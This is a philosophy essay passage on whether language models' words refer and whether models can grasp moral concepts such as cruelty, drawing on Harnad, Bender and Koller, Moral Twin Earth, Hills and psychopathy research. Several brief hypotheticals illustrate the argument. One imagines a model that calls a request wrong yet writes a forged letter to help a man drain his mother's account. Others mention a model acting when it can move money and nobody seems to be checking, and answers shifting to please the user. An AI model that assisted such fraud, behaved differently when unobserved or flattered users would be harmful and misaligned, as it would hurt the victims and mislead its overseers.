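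## How words learned from text could refer to anything

Searle's argument applies to programs in general, but there is a more specific worry about language models that would remain even if he were wrong. People learn the word "hamburger" in a world that contains hamburgers, whereas a model trained only on text has only other words to learn from. It is not obvious how its word "hamburger" could refer to hamburgers, or its word "mercy" to mercy.

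### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol with what it stands for, beyond its connections with other symbols. Harnad asked how a system could ground its symbols by itself, so that their meaning was not just "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). His argument depends on the assumption that relations among symbols never determine what any symbol is about.

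Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad was more hopeful than Searle. Harnad thought a system could ground its symbols if it also had sensory representations, some that copied the shapes of objects and others that picked out what all members of a category have in common. These would ground a basic stock of words. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he thought combining those words could produce the rest of the language. A child who knows horses and stripes, for example, can learn "zebra" from a description. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking a word to a picture inside the same system only joins one representation to another, without explaining what makes the picture a picture of a horse.

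*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, gives the best-known recent version of this worry. In its thought experiment, two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus, which knows no English and has never seen the islands, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering the messages itself. Suppose a castaway apologises for having steered the ship onto the rocks. The octopus replies "I forgive you", because signals like that usually follow signals like his. It seems wrong to say that the octopus has forgiven him, or even told him anything.

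Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them, and they assume that nobody can learn this relation from the words alone. They expected the octopus to give itself away when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that, contrary to this prediction, language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore strengthen the story so that the castaways might never notice the substitution. The 
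remaining intuition is that the octopus's messages have no meaning except what the castaways read into them. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), for example, still makes this objection to today's systems, holding that statistical associations without links to the world do not represent meanings.

Harnad's premise is about what meaning symbols have, while Bender and Koller's is about what a learner can find out. Mandelkern and Linzen draw attention to this difference in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), because a word might refer to something even if its user could never discover what it refers to.

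### Borrowing a word's reference

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a student called Luke who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend that Peano proved it. His text is a false claim about Peano, even though the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is actually true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the marks would not refer to Peano or anyone else.

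Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke differs from the ants because of the history of the word he uses. He got "Peano" from people who got it from other people, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Their argument applies externalism, the view made famous by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam that what a word refers to can depend on facts outside its user's head. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they belong to a community in which it does. A language model's training text consists of words with histories like these. If the model counts as a member of the community, its words refer too, even if it has never seen an elm.

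They illustrate this with the imagined case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that his words refer to things outside. This suggests that reference does not require the senses. But because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, his case leaves open whether reference requires wants and intentions.

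Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that using a word to refer to something does require intentions. They can cite Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor. On his view, a speaker who borrows a name's reference must intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very undemanding, since small children refer to things without thinking about their speech community. They leave open whether a language model could have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it could not, because a model learns only to predict tokens, so that is all it could intend to do, if it intends anything.

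Current language models represent "play" differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play", as Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*. This weakens the argument that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether it means the animal or a cricket bat, so that nothing inside the model could make the word mean one and not the other. The encoding is the same only at the first step of processing. It is harder to say whether separating the two uses amounts to intending one of them, but it is not obvious that models lack that intention.

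In 2021, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever tried to explain reference without appealing to intentions. They proposed that a name used by an AI system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received under that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of men are called Muhammad. If most of the training text using that name was about the boxer Muhammad Ali, the proposal implies that a model telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about Ali.

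Even if a language model's words inherit their reference from human use, that would not by itself show that the model grasps moral concepts. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and the theory can extend to language models because it requires so little knowledge. A model's "mercy" could refer to mercy in the same way, and the model could still be as ignorant of mercy as Luke is of Peano.

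### Meaning as a place in a network

A more ambitious reply is that relations among words can supply meaning, so the learner with the Chinese dictionary can learn more from it than Harnad thought. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) uses the example of a postage stamp, which could be made of clear glass, be too small to see or be larger than a house. Some country might even track its stamps entirely online. Something is a stamp because of how it relates to letters, payment and delivery. A model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to have them delivered has therefore learned part of what "stamp" means. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. It is attractive for terms such as "force", "mass" and "acceleration", which students learn together through the equation *F = ma* and could hardly learn one at a time.

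There is evidence that models pick up such networks. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, researchers showed GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only on text, how a few colour words correspond to the numerical codes that screens use for colours. GPT-3 then gave good codes for colour words that were not among the examples, so the relations among its colour words must have roughly matched those among the colours. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) cautions that the theory traditionally requires more than this similarity, since a thinker must also be sensitive to what follows from a concept and how it combines with others.

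But many different sets of things can share one structure. If a system has learned only that orange is closer to red than to green, then "red", "orange" and "green" could equally well refer to London, Reading and Bristol, because Reading is closer to London than to Bristol. Adding more words and relations rules out these places, but the mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that no amount of added structure can settle what the words refer to. Given enough objects of any kind, one can always define relations among them that match the pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and statistics as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and write the same sentences.

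Their story is a problem for anyone who thinks that structure alone gives words their meaning, but Mandelkern and Linzen can say that the two models' words refer to different things because they come from different communities. The two theories may work best together, with the history of words fixing what they refer to and the network supplying some of the knowledge that Luke lacked. Structure may be enough by itself for words such as "and" and "or", which don't name anything. "Forgive" seems to lie somewhere between "and" and "hamburger", because much of what there is to know about forgiving is how it relates to wrongs, apologies, blame and trust.

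### Jobs acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that structure is not enough, and they turn to theories of how brain states come to be about things to find what is missing. Certain neurons in the visual cortex fire when an edge is in view, so their firing carries information about edges, just as smoke carries information about fire. Unlike smoke, the neurons can misrepresent, because natural selection gave them the function of detecting edges and they sometimes fail to perform it. Theories such as Dretske's therefore require both information and a function acquired through selection or learning.

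A language model's states plausibly carry information about the world, since people wrote its training text while dealing with the world. This information is second-hand, but so is most people's knowledge of enriched uranium. The requirement about function is harder to meet, because the function of a model that learns only to predict text concerns text. If an author wrote something false, the model fulfils its function by predicting the falsehood.

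Training on human feedback could connect a model's words to the world, because raters judge its answers partly by whether they are true. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, getting facts right then becomes part of the model's function, so if it outputs the false claim that Peano proved the incompleteness theorems, it has failed at that function and misrepresented the world. They say they are not claiming that the model understands anything.

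Schüle doubts that feedback matters so much, because it mainly adjusts a model's output, and earlier models without it had similar abilities with language. This objection partly fails, because on a historical theory a small adjustment can confer a function if it happened for the right reason. A more serious difficulty is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. The model may have acquired the function of telling the truth or only that of pleasing raters, and its history fits both descriptions. Philosophers have the same problem with frogs, which snap at small dark pellets as well as flies, so it is unclear whether a frog's brain represents flies or just small dark things. Training on problems whose answers a program can check avoids the need for raters, but nobody has a program that can check answers about mercy.

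### Treating a system as a believer

Dennett's answer depends less on where a system's states came from. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a chess computer works out what its electric currents will do. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so predicts that it will move its queen out of danger. Only the intentional stance is much use to an opponent. Dennett held that something really has beliefs if we can reliably predict a wide variety of its behaviour from the intentional stance. A thermostat hardly qualifies, because we learn nothing by attributing beliefs to it that we couldn't learn from its wiring diagram.

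Attributing beliefs is much more useful for predicting language models than for predicting thermostats. If the woman whose brother took the savings describes the theft to a chatbot and later asks who owes money to whom, we can predict its answer by supposing that it believes what she wrote. Nobody could predict the answer by reading the model's billions of weights. But the strategy sometimes fails, because a model may give one answer to a neutral question and the opposite answer when the user hints at what she would like to hear, and no single belief predicts both. Dennett can accept this because he thinks belief comes in degrees.

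Ned Block's lookup table is a harder case for Dennett. We could predict its replies well by treating it as a wise friend, but it only retrieves lines its programmers wrote. Dennett could answer that no such machine could exist and that his account is about things we might actually meet. That is a reasonable defence of the intentional stance as a working method. It is a less convincing defence of the stance as an account of what belief is, because it seems the table would have no beliefs even if the universe were large enough to hold it.

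In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever defend the boldest view in this debate, that systems like ChatGPT have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They start from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions, and infer mental states from these step by step. They argue that whoever answers a question normally knows something, whoever knows something believes it, and whoever acts has intentions. They regard the objection "it's just predicting the next word" as a fallacy, since one could equally say that a person is just a collection of cells. They leave consciousness aside. They treat behaviour as evidence of mental states and, unlike Dennett, do not equate having a belief with being predictable.

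Their argument depends mostly on its first step. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that ChatGPT produces text that we can use as an answer, just as we could read a warning in the ants' trail if it happened to spell one. Cappelen and Dever reply that people who say ChatGPT answered them are speaking literally. But people also say that a search engine knows where the nearest chemist is, and few would infer from this that it has beliefs. Still, the argument gives critics a reason to explain which mental state is missing and why it matters.

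### Words that nobody can point to

Nobody can point at wrongness the way a parent can point at a hamburger. Film of the brother emptying his mother's account would look the same if she had asked him to do it, so giving an AI cameras and a robot body, as the robot reply proposes, helps little here.

Harnad's method of building new words from grounded ones helps only partly. One might explain "forgive" as giving up one's resentment towards somebody who has done one wrong. But "wrong" appears in the explanation, and it is hard to build "wrong" out of anything a sensor can detect. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that for any purely descriptive account of goodness, such as being pleasant, one can grant that something fits the description and still sensibly ask whether it is good. The same seems true of "wrong" and "causes pain". ("Resentment" raises the separate question of whether one must have felt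 it.)

People learn moral words largely through conversation, as others blame, excuse, apologise and tell stories. In this respect, "wrong" is easier to learn from text than "hamburger". Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, go further and conclude that language models already grasp morality. They describe values such as fairness as social objects, made up of everything a society has come to associate with them over a long history of disagreement. On their account, a child learns fairness by absorbing some of these associations, and a model absorbs far more because so much of the disagreement is written down. They don't consider the lack of a body a handicap, and think it may even help, since a body ties its owner to one point of view.

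Pock and colleagues admit that the written record leaves out cultures that pass on their values by word of mouth, and that it preserves much injustice. They also admit that a model lacks what they call prioritisation, the ability to settle on one context and mean one thing by a word. It has everyone's idea of fairness at once, much as a whole society does. So what they mean by "in concept" is a weaker achievement than the one the grasp premise is about. It matters more that a judge can tell whether a particular prisoner should receive mercy than that she has read every theory of it. Because they think a model has everyone's idea of fairness, Pock and colleagues also take an unusual view of feedback training. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training can connect a model's words to the world, while Pock and colleagues think it removes most of the moral systems a model has learned and leaves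 those of its developers.

### Moral Twin Earth

None of this shows that a model's "wrong" means what ours does, and there is a well-known reason to think that moral words work differently from names. It starts from Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. Putnam held that the Twin Earthlings' word "water" refers to XYZ, even before anyone there knows chemistry, because XYZ is what they have been calling "water". If a visitor from Earth says "this isn't water" and her host says "yes, it is", both are right, because they are using different words that sound alike.

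Some philosophers, notably Richard Boyd, argued similarly that a moral word refers to whatever property causes and regulates our use of it. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued against this account in the early 1990s by imagining a second planet, Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use "wrong" just as we do, to criticise one another and to decide what to do. But suppose our use of "wrong" is regulated, roughly, by whether an act has worse results than the alternatives, and theirs by whether it breaks certain duties, whatever the results. Their use differs because they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily.

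Suppose a doctor from each planet stands at the bed of a dying man who asks whether his son is still alive. The son died that morning. The doctor from Earth thinks a kind lie would not be wrong, and the doctor from the other planet thinks it would be. They seem to disagree, and one of them will have to give way before somebody answers the man. If moral words worked like "water", the doctors would mean different things by "wrong" and both would be right. Horgan and Timmons conclude that the two doctors' words share a meaning because they play the same role in guiding action and blame, although different properties cause their use.

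The argument is not conclusive. Some critics reply that people can disagree about what to do even when they mean different things by their words, so the doctors' disagreement doesn't show that "wrong" has one meaning. Others doubt that our intuitions about an imaginary language tell us much about our own. But the account that Horgan and Timmons attack implies that the doctors could settle their dispute by agreeing to use two different words. Most people would probably find this harder to accept than the idea that the meaning of "wrong" has something to do with what the word is for.

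Suppose a language model learns "wrong" from our texts and applies it exactly as we do. A man asks it to help him empty his mother's account. It replies that this would be wrong, then writes the forged letter he needs, and it does the same with every other request it calls wrong. Its use of the word has the right history and picks out the right acts, but has no effect on what the model does. If Horgan and Timmons are right about what matters, the model uses "wrong" much as an anthropologist uses "taboo" when she reports the customs of people whose beliefs she doesn't share. A second model might apply the word a little differently from us, but refuse, warn and change its plans when it calls something wrong. It would be the better candidate for meaning what we mean, and we could explain the differences as mistaken moral views.

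People also do things that they call wrong, which complicates the argument. Philosophers dispute whether a moral judgement must motivate the person who makes it, but Horgan and Timmons compare whole communities, not individuals. Perhaps a cynic's "wrong" still condemns because of how everyone else uses the word, as Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because of other people. If so, "wrong" could also keep its role, along with its history, when the model that writes the forged letter uses it.

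Theories of meaning disagree about whether a model's word "wrong" means what ours does. If a word's causal history fixes its meaning, it does once the model counts as a member of our linguistic community, however the model behaves. The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment casts doubt on this account. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the model's "wrong" doesn't mean what ours does, because none of its words mean anything. Pock and colleagues would say it does, because the model has learned the word's associations, including that people try not to do what they call wrong. But a model could learn this about people without its own use of "wrong" guiding what it does.

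On the other theories, the question remains open. Conceptual role theorists disagree about whether a concept's role includes guiding action as well as reasoning. If it does, Piantadosi and Hill's evidence about relations among words covers only part of that role. If meaning depends on functions acquired in training, it depends on what the training rewarded. Raters usually reward refusals of harmful requests, which could give a model's "wrong" the function of guiding what it does, or could merely train the model to recognise what raters dislike. On Dennett's view, we would have to test whether supposing that a model thinks theft is wrong predicts both what it says and what it does, for instance when it can move money and nobody seems to be checking.

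## What it takes to grasp a moral concept

A language model's word "mercy" could refer to mercy even if the model knew almost nothing about it, so the grasp premise must be about more than reference. People who say that machines do not grasp moral concepts may have in mind any of four kinds of grasp, and it is possible to have one kind without the next.

### Four kinds of grasp

An old woman in a nursing home cannot get out of bed without help. Every evening a carer puts her dinner on a table just out of her reach, tells her to enjoy it, and takes it away an hour later.

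A trainee on the same corridor has verbal command of the concept of cruelty, which means she uses the word correctly and knows what it implies. She knows cruelty is worse than thoughtlessness and that nobody can be cruel to a chair. But she reads "encourage independence" in the woman's notes, assumes the table is part of the plan and thinks no more about it. An inspector visiting the home is better at application, which means recognising new cases and explaining why they count. He notices the cold food and the carer's smile, and can explain that the carer is enjoying the woman's helplessness.

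The home's manager sees everything the inspector sees and would explain it the same way. But it doesn't trouble him, and staff are hard to find, so he does nothing. He lacks care, which here means being moved by what a concept picks out, and in the way the concept calls for. The second condition rules out the carer, who is moved too, but in the wrong way. A man with less insight would simply have shouted at her, so the carer must apply the concept fairly well to be cruel in the way he is.

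A young nurse finds out, is horrified and reports the carer. She has never been treated cruelly or been cruel to anyone. She has the first three kinds of grasp but lacks acquaintance, which is first-hand experience of what the concept is about. The old woman has it because she has suffered cruelty, and the carer has it because he has inflicted it.

The four do not always come in this order. A four-year-old grandson who pushes the table closer may care about what is happening without knowing the word "cruel". Someone can also lack the later ones and still grasp much of the concept. When Pope Leo says that AI systems do not know love from within, he seems to mean acquaintance, and when he says that they know nothing of compassion, he may mean care. A system could lack both and still recognise cruelty as well as the inspector does.

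### Deferring to people who know better

Even a person's command of a word can be incomplete. In 1979, the philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, but who also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. As retold in *Foundations of Mind* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), the man gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

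We would naturally say that the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along. If he had been using a private concept that covered thighs as well as joints, his belief would have been true, and the doctor would have given him no reason to abandon it. So he seems to have had the ordinary concept but partly misunderstood it.

Burge then imagines the same man, with the same aches and the same inner life, in a community where people use "arthritis" for pains in the thigh as well. He holds that this man would probably have no beliefs about arthritis, and concludes that people's concepts depend partly on the community around them. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, denies that the story comes close to showing what philosophers on either side say it shows. But only the first stage matters here. A person can think about arthritis without fully understanding it, because he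 defers to people who know better.

It is less clear that an AI system can defer to anyone about what a word means. Training makes a model's use of words resemble other people's, but that isn't enough for deference, since recalibrating a thermometer also brings its readings into line with a standard. A model may withdraw a claim when a user corrects it, which looks more like what the patient does. However, the patient accepts the correction because he thinks his doctor knows about arthritis, and he would ignore a stranger who gave him an absurd definition of it. A model that accepted both corrections would merely be giving in to whoever corrected it.

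To defer to better-informed users of a word, a system would have to tell good corrections from bad ones and then use the word as corrected. Neither seems to require a body or feelings. Some philosophers will say that the system must also intend to use the word as others do, but a system that reliably sought out and followed better-informed users would plausibly have that intention.

Deference helps less with moral concepts, because no one is an authority on them as a doctor is on disease. Many schoolmasters in Victorian England would have denied that flogging a boy for bad Latin was cruel. The reformers who called it cruel were using the word correctly, and if they had deferred to the schoolmasters, they would have withdrawn a true claim. A system that called cruel whatever its community called cruel would have agreed with the schoolmasters. It might share the community's concept as Burge's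 patient shares his doctor's, but it could never discover that the community was applying the concept badly.

### Whether cruel acts have anything in common

If deferring is not enough, a system must be able to work out for itself which acts are cruel. Some philosophers have thought that nobody could do this without entering into the values of the people who use the word. Their argument concerns thick concepts, such as cruelty, which both describe and evaluate. Bernard Williams, who did much to make these concepts a subject in moral philosophy, said in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that the world guides our use of them and that they guide what we do. Whether someone has been brutal depends on the facts, and calling him brutal normally gives people a reason to stop him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that philosophers have used this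 mixture of description and evaluation to question whether facts and values are separate.

One way to defend the separation is to split the concept into a description and an attitude. "Cruel" might mean "causes suffering on purpose and without need", with disapproval added. If so, someone who didn't share the disapproval could learn the description and predict exactly which new acts other people would call cruel. John McDowell argued against this in 1981, doubting that a thick concept such as cruelty always has a descriptive part that one could learn by itself.

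His doubt becomes more persuasive when we try to write the description down. The carer causes suffering with a table. A daughter can be cruel by reading her father's love letters aloud to guests, and a wife by answering an apology with silence. A truthful remark about a dead child can be crueller than a lie. But dentists cause pain on purpose and are not cruel. The phrase "without need" excludes dentists, but then we have to decide what counts as a need, and admirals once thought flogging was necessary to run a navy. It is hard to say which needs justify suffering without making the kind of evaluation the description was supposed to leave out.

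McDowell accepted that cruelty depends on the facts. If two evenings in the nursing home are alike in every detail, including what everyone knows and wants, then either both involve cruelty or neither does. But he argued that cruel acts, listed in purely descriptive terms, might look like a jumble to anyone who did not see why people mind them.

In a 2000 paper, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected that this makes it mysterious how anyone learns the word. Children hear a limited number of examples and then mostly agree about new cases. If the examples had nothing descriptive in common, this agreement would be inexplicable. A follower of McDowell can answer that children continue in the same way because they share reactions, such as pity for the victim. But a child's brain produces this pity in response to what she sees and hears, so there must be a pattern in those things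 that a brain can detect, though it may be far too complicated to write down.

A language model can learn a pattern from examples without anyone writing the pattern down. If a model that cares about nothing could sort unfamiliar acts into cruel and not cruel as well as a thoughtful person can, that would be strong evidence against the claim that only people who share an evaluative outlook can follow its concepts.

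A model's success in using moral concepts would be weaker evidence against McDowell himself. He was discussing an outsider who does not even try to understand why the insiders care, whereas a model learns from the insiders' own complaints, excuses and quarrels. The model resembles an observer Williams described, who lives among people with unfamiliar values and can anticipate how they will use their concepts, and even join in their discussions, without making the concepts his own. A model could likewise succeed by representing what people care about without caring about it.

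A stricter test would give a system only bare descriptions of movements, injuries and sounds, labelled cruel or not cruel, and no text in which anybody praises or blames. McDowell's argument suggests that the system would fail as soon as it met a new kind of cruelty. The test would be difficult to run, because ordinary reports of what people do are full of words such as "mocked" and "abandoned", which imply a moral judgement. In any test, success with familiar examples would prove little. Suppose a man arranges for a widow to receive automatic birthday greetings from her dead husband's account because he enjoys her distress. Most people would recognise this as cruel, but a system that had learned only to associate cruelty with blows, insults and hunger would not.

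### Seeing why an act is wrong

Application includes both sorting cases correctly and saying why. The philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential account of the second part in 2009, distinguishing knowing that something is wrong from understanding why it is. In one of her examples, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but begins to suspect that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

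According to Hills, understanding why an act is wrong is a set of abilities. A person who understands this can follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, and conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong. She can also draw conclusions about a similar case in which the reasons are slightly different, and reach a different conclusion if those reasons support one.

Suppose the inspector tells the trainee that the carer is being cruel. The trainee now knows this in the way Eleanor knows about meat. If she also understands it, she will see what is wrong when another carer turns a talkative old man's wheelchair to face the wall. She will also see that putting a table out of reach may not be cruel if the patient has agreed to practise standing up and a physiotherapist is waiting beside her. Someone who had learned only to look for tables out of reach would get the second case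 wrong.

Hills thinks understanding matters because it lets people act for the right reasons and justify themselves to others. Her standard may be too intellectual, however, if it requires the ability to explain. A kind nurse might notice and stop every cruelty on her ward, yet be very bad at explaining why any of them was wrong. She doesn't seem to understand less than an articulate colleague who notices half as much. The ability to explain may be a sign of understanding rather than a requirement for it. Either way, judges and doctors need that ability more than most people do, because others are entitled to ask for their reasons.

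All of Hills's abilities are things that a thinker can do, so her account does not exclude machines in advance. It does suggest how a system might seem to have them when it does not. A system could reach its verdict in one way and then write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with it. One check is to change the fact that the explanation relies on. If a system says that the carer is cruel because the woman cannot get up, it ought to reconsider when it learns that she can walk perfectly well and prefers to eat later. If its verdict stays the same, the stated reason was probably not doing any work. People also invent reasons afterwards, so one failure would not show that a system understands nothing. (How current systems do on checks of this sort is a matter for the tests themselves.)

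### Agreeing that it is wrong and not caring

The manager could pass all of Hills's tests and agree that the carer's behaviour is wrong, yet feel no inclination to stop it. Many philosophers think this description must be mistaken. According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive to oppose it. Laziness or fear may outweigh this motive, but if the manager has no such motive, internalists say he does not really judge the act to be wrong.

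In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare pointed out that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas. When the manager calls the carer's behaviour wrong, he may mean only that other people call it "wrong". Similarly, an atheist can say that eating steak on Good Friday is a sin. He could use the word "sin" correctly for years, and even correct a Catholic who misused it, without thinking that anything was a sin. On Hare's view, the language model that calls forging a letter wrong and then forges it might also be using the word in inverted commas.

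Michael Smith defended internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994) with a comparison to colour. He imagined a person, blind from birth, whose machine lets her feel through her skin how surfaces reflect light. She calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anybody. Some people will say that she has the concept of red, and others that having the concept requires the ability to experience seeing red. Smith argued that her reliability cannot settle the dispute, because both sides accept that she is reliable. Similarly, applying "wrong" reliably does not prove that someone is making moral judgements.

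This is a fair point, but it does not prove that he isn't making them. The blind woman may also understand red better than the comparison assumes. She can argue about paint, and she can be right about a tomato when a sighted person has misjudged it in bad light. It seems harsh to say she has no concept of red. One could just as well say that she has the concept but has never had the experience. If that is the better description, someone who applies "wrong" reliably and is never moved may also have the concept and lack something else.

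Smith therefore gives a separate argument for internalism. When an argument convinces a good person that she has been wrong about how to treat her patients, her motives change along with her opinion. Internalists can explain this easily. Externalists, who deny that moral judgements must motivate, have to suppose that she wants to do whatever is right and derives her other motives from that. Smith objects that a good person cares about her patients directly. On the externalist account, he says, she would care about them only because it was right to, which would make a fetish of morality. But a nurse can surely be fond of her patients and also want to do right, and the second motive is useful on days when the first one fails.

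Smith also allows that a nurse with severe depression may still judge that cruelty is wrong and feel nothing about it, so he claims only that moral judgements motivate people insofar as they are rational. This is more plausible than the original claim, but it makes it harder to conclude that someone without motivation is not making a moral judgement, since they may be making one and failing to be rational.

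Externalists usually appeal to the amoralist, who makes moral judgements but is indifferent to them. David Brink argued in the 1980s that we can imagine a person who regards something as a genuine moral demand, not just as what others call one, and still doesn't care. Hare's account has trouble with some amoralists. Suppose the manager lives among people who see nothing wrong with force-feeding geese. He reads an argument against it, decides that his neighbours are all mistaken and orders foie gras for dinner. He cannot mean that force-feeding is what other people call "wrong", because they don't call it that. Hare might say that the manager means what better-informed people would call wrong, but this comes close to meaning that it is wrong.

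The externalists seem to have the stronger argument, though the dispute is partly about how to use the word "judgement". Both sides agree that the manager can tell cruelty from kindness and explain the difference. If he shouldn't be running a nursing home, it is because he doesn't act on that difference, whether or not his judgements are sincere.

### What psychopaths understand

Psychopaths are the real people closest to amoralists. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described one patient for whom goodness, evil and love had "no actual meaning, no power to move him". Sackris recounts in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that Cleckley compared this intelligent man to someone who is colour-blind without knowing it, and who can repeat the words and glibly say that he understands. Cleckley treated being unmoved and not understanding as almost the same thing, but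 one may occur without the other.

In 1995, the psychologist Robert Blair tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral transgressions, such as hitting someone, from conventional ones, such as talking in class. He used a task developed for children. From about the age of three, most children say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths in secure psychiatric care and to other offenders who were not psychopaths. Six of the ten psychopaths failed to draw the distinction in the normal way. Blair attributed this to their lack of empathy. He thought that someone who doesn't feel for victims has no reason to treat hitting differently from talking.

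Many philosophers took this to show that psychopaths do not understand morality, but six people are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The psychopaths also made the opposite mistake to the one Blair had predicted. He expected them to say that hitting would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but they said that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission, as though every rule were a moral one. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of an early release. That is plausible, but if so, their answers do not show what they really thought.

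In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 imprisoned offenders, with varying degrees of psychopathy, a list of transgressions. They told the offenders that half of these would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, so that nobody could appear virtuous by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the list, but intelligence and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

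Levy (2013) argues in *Psychopaths and blame* that the new instructions changed the question. Blair asked offenders what they themselves thought, but the new instructions in effect asked which acts normal people would consider wrong regardless of the rules. An anthropologist could answer that question about a society whose morality she rejects. Levy adds that intelligence accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in performance, which makes sense if the task was to work out how others use moral language. Offenders who scored higher on the emotional component of psychopathy also did worse, even though they knew that half the items belonged in each category.

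Levy's objection is close to Hare's point about inverted commas, but it does not depend on internalism, because he does not infer that psychopaths lack moral beliefs from the fact that they are unmoved. He predicts that, if asked the right questions and given no reason to make a good impression, they would deny that some moral rules bind them at all. Psychologists can test this prediction, which is an advantage over most of the debate about amoralists. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes one attempt to separate people's own moral standards from their understanding of society's. Researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. According to the review, the results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ in both their own standards and their understanding of society's.

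Levy's objection weakens the 2012 result but doesn't restore Blair's. Sackris's claim that every attempt to replicate Blair's finding has failed is slightly too strong. Levy describes a study of young offenders in which those high in psychopathy could tell moral from conventional transgressions, but could not reliably do so by asking whether an authority might permit them. They had apparently learned the distinction in some other way.

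Other kinds of test also find differences, but mostly small ones. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.16 for dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and 0.10 for tests of moral reasoning, so psychopathy accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and 1 per cent in the reasoning tests. Even the larger figure is hard to interpret, because willingness to sacrifice one person for five counted as the unusual answer, and many moral philosophers would give it.

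The differences may be greater when a judgement depends on the victim's distress. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopathic offenders with 25 others and found that the psychopaths differed only in judging accidental harms, which they considered more acceptable. This fits the idea that they give less weight to suffering, because when someone causes harm with innocent intentions, the victim's injury is the main reason to condemn the act. However, the study was small and found only one difference among several comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

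Moral judgement does not seem to vary with care in a study of 102 students by Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. For each dilemma, they asked the students whether the act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were readier to say that they would sacrifice someone, but no readier to call it acceptable. This is roughly what an externalist would expect. But the students were not diagnosed psychopaths, and what they said they would do in an imaginary emergency may not be what they would do in a real one.

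Together, the studies make it unlikely that a person needs normal empathy to tell cruelty from bad manners. They suggest that people with unusually little concern for others can talk competently about moral concepts and apply them nearly as well as anyone, though possibly less well where the victim's suffering matters most. The studies do not refute internalism, because an internalist can reply that these people are only tracking what others call wrong. They also do not show that care is useless for learning moral concepts, since psychopaths grow up among people who do care and can copy them. A language model is in a similar position, because people who cared wrote much of the text it learns from.

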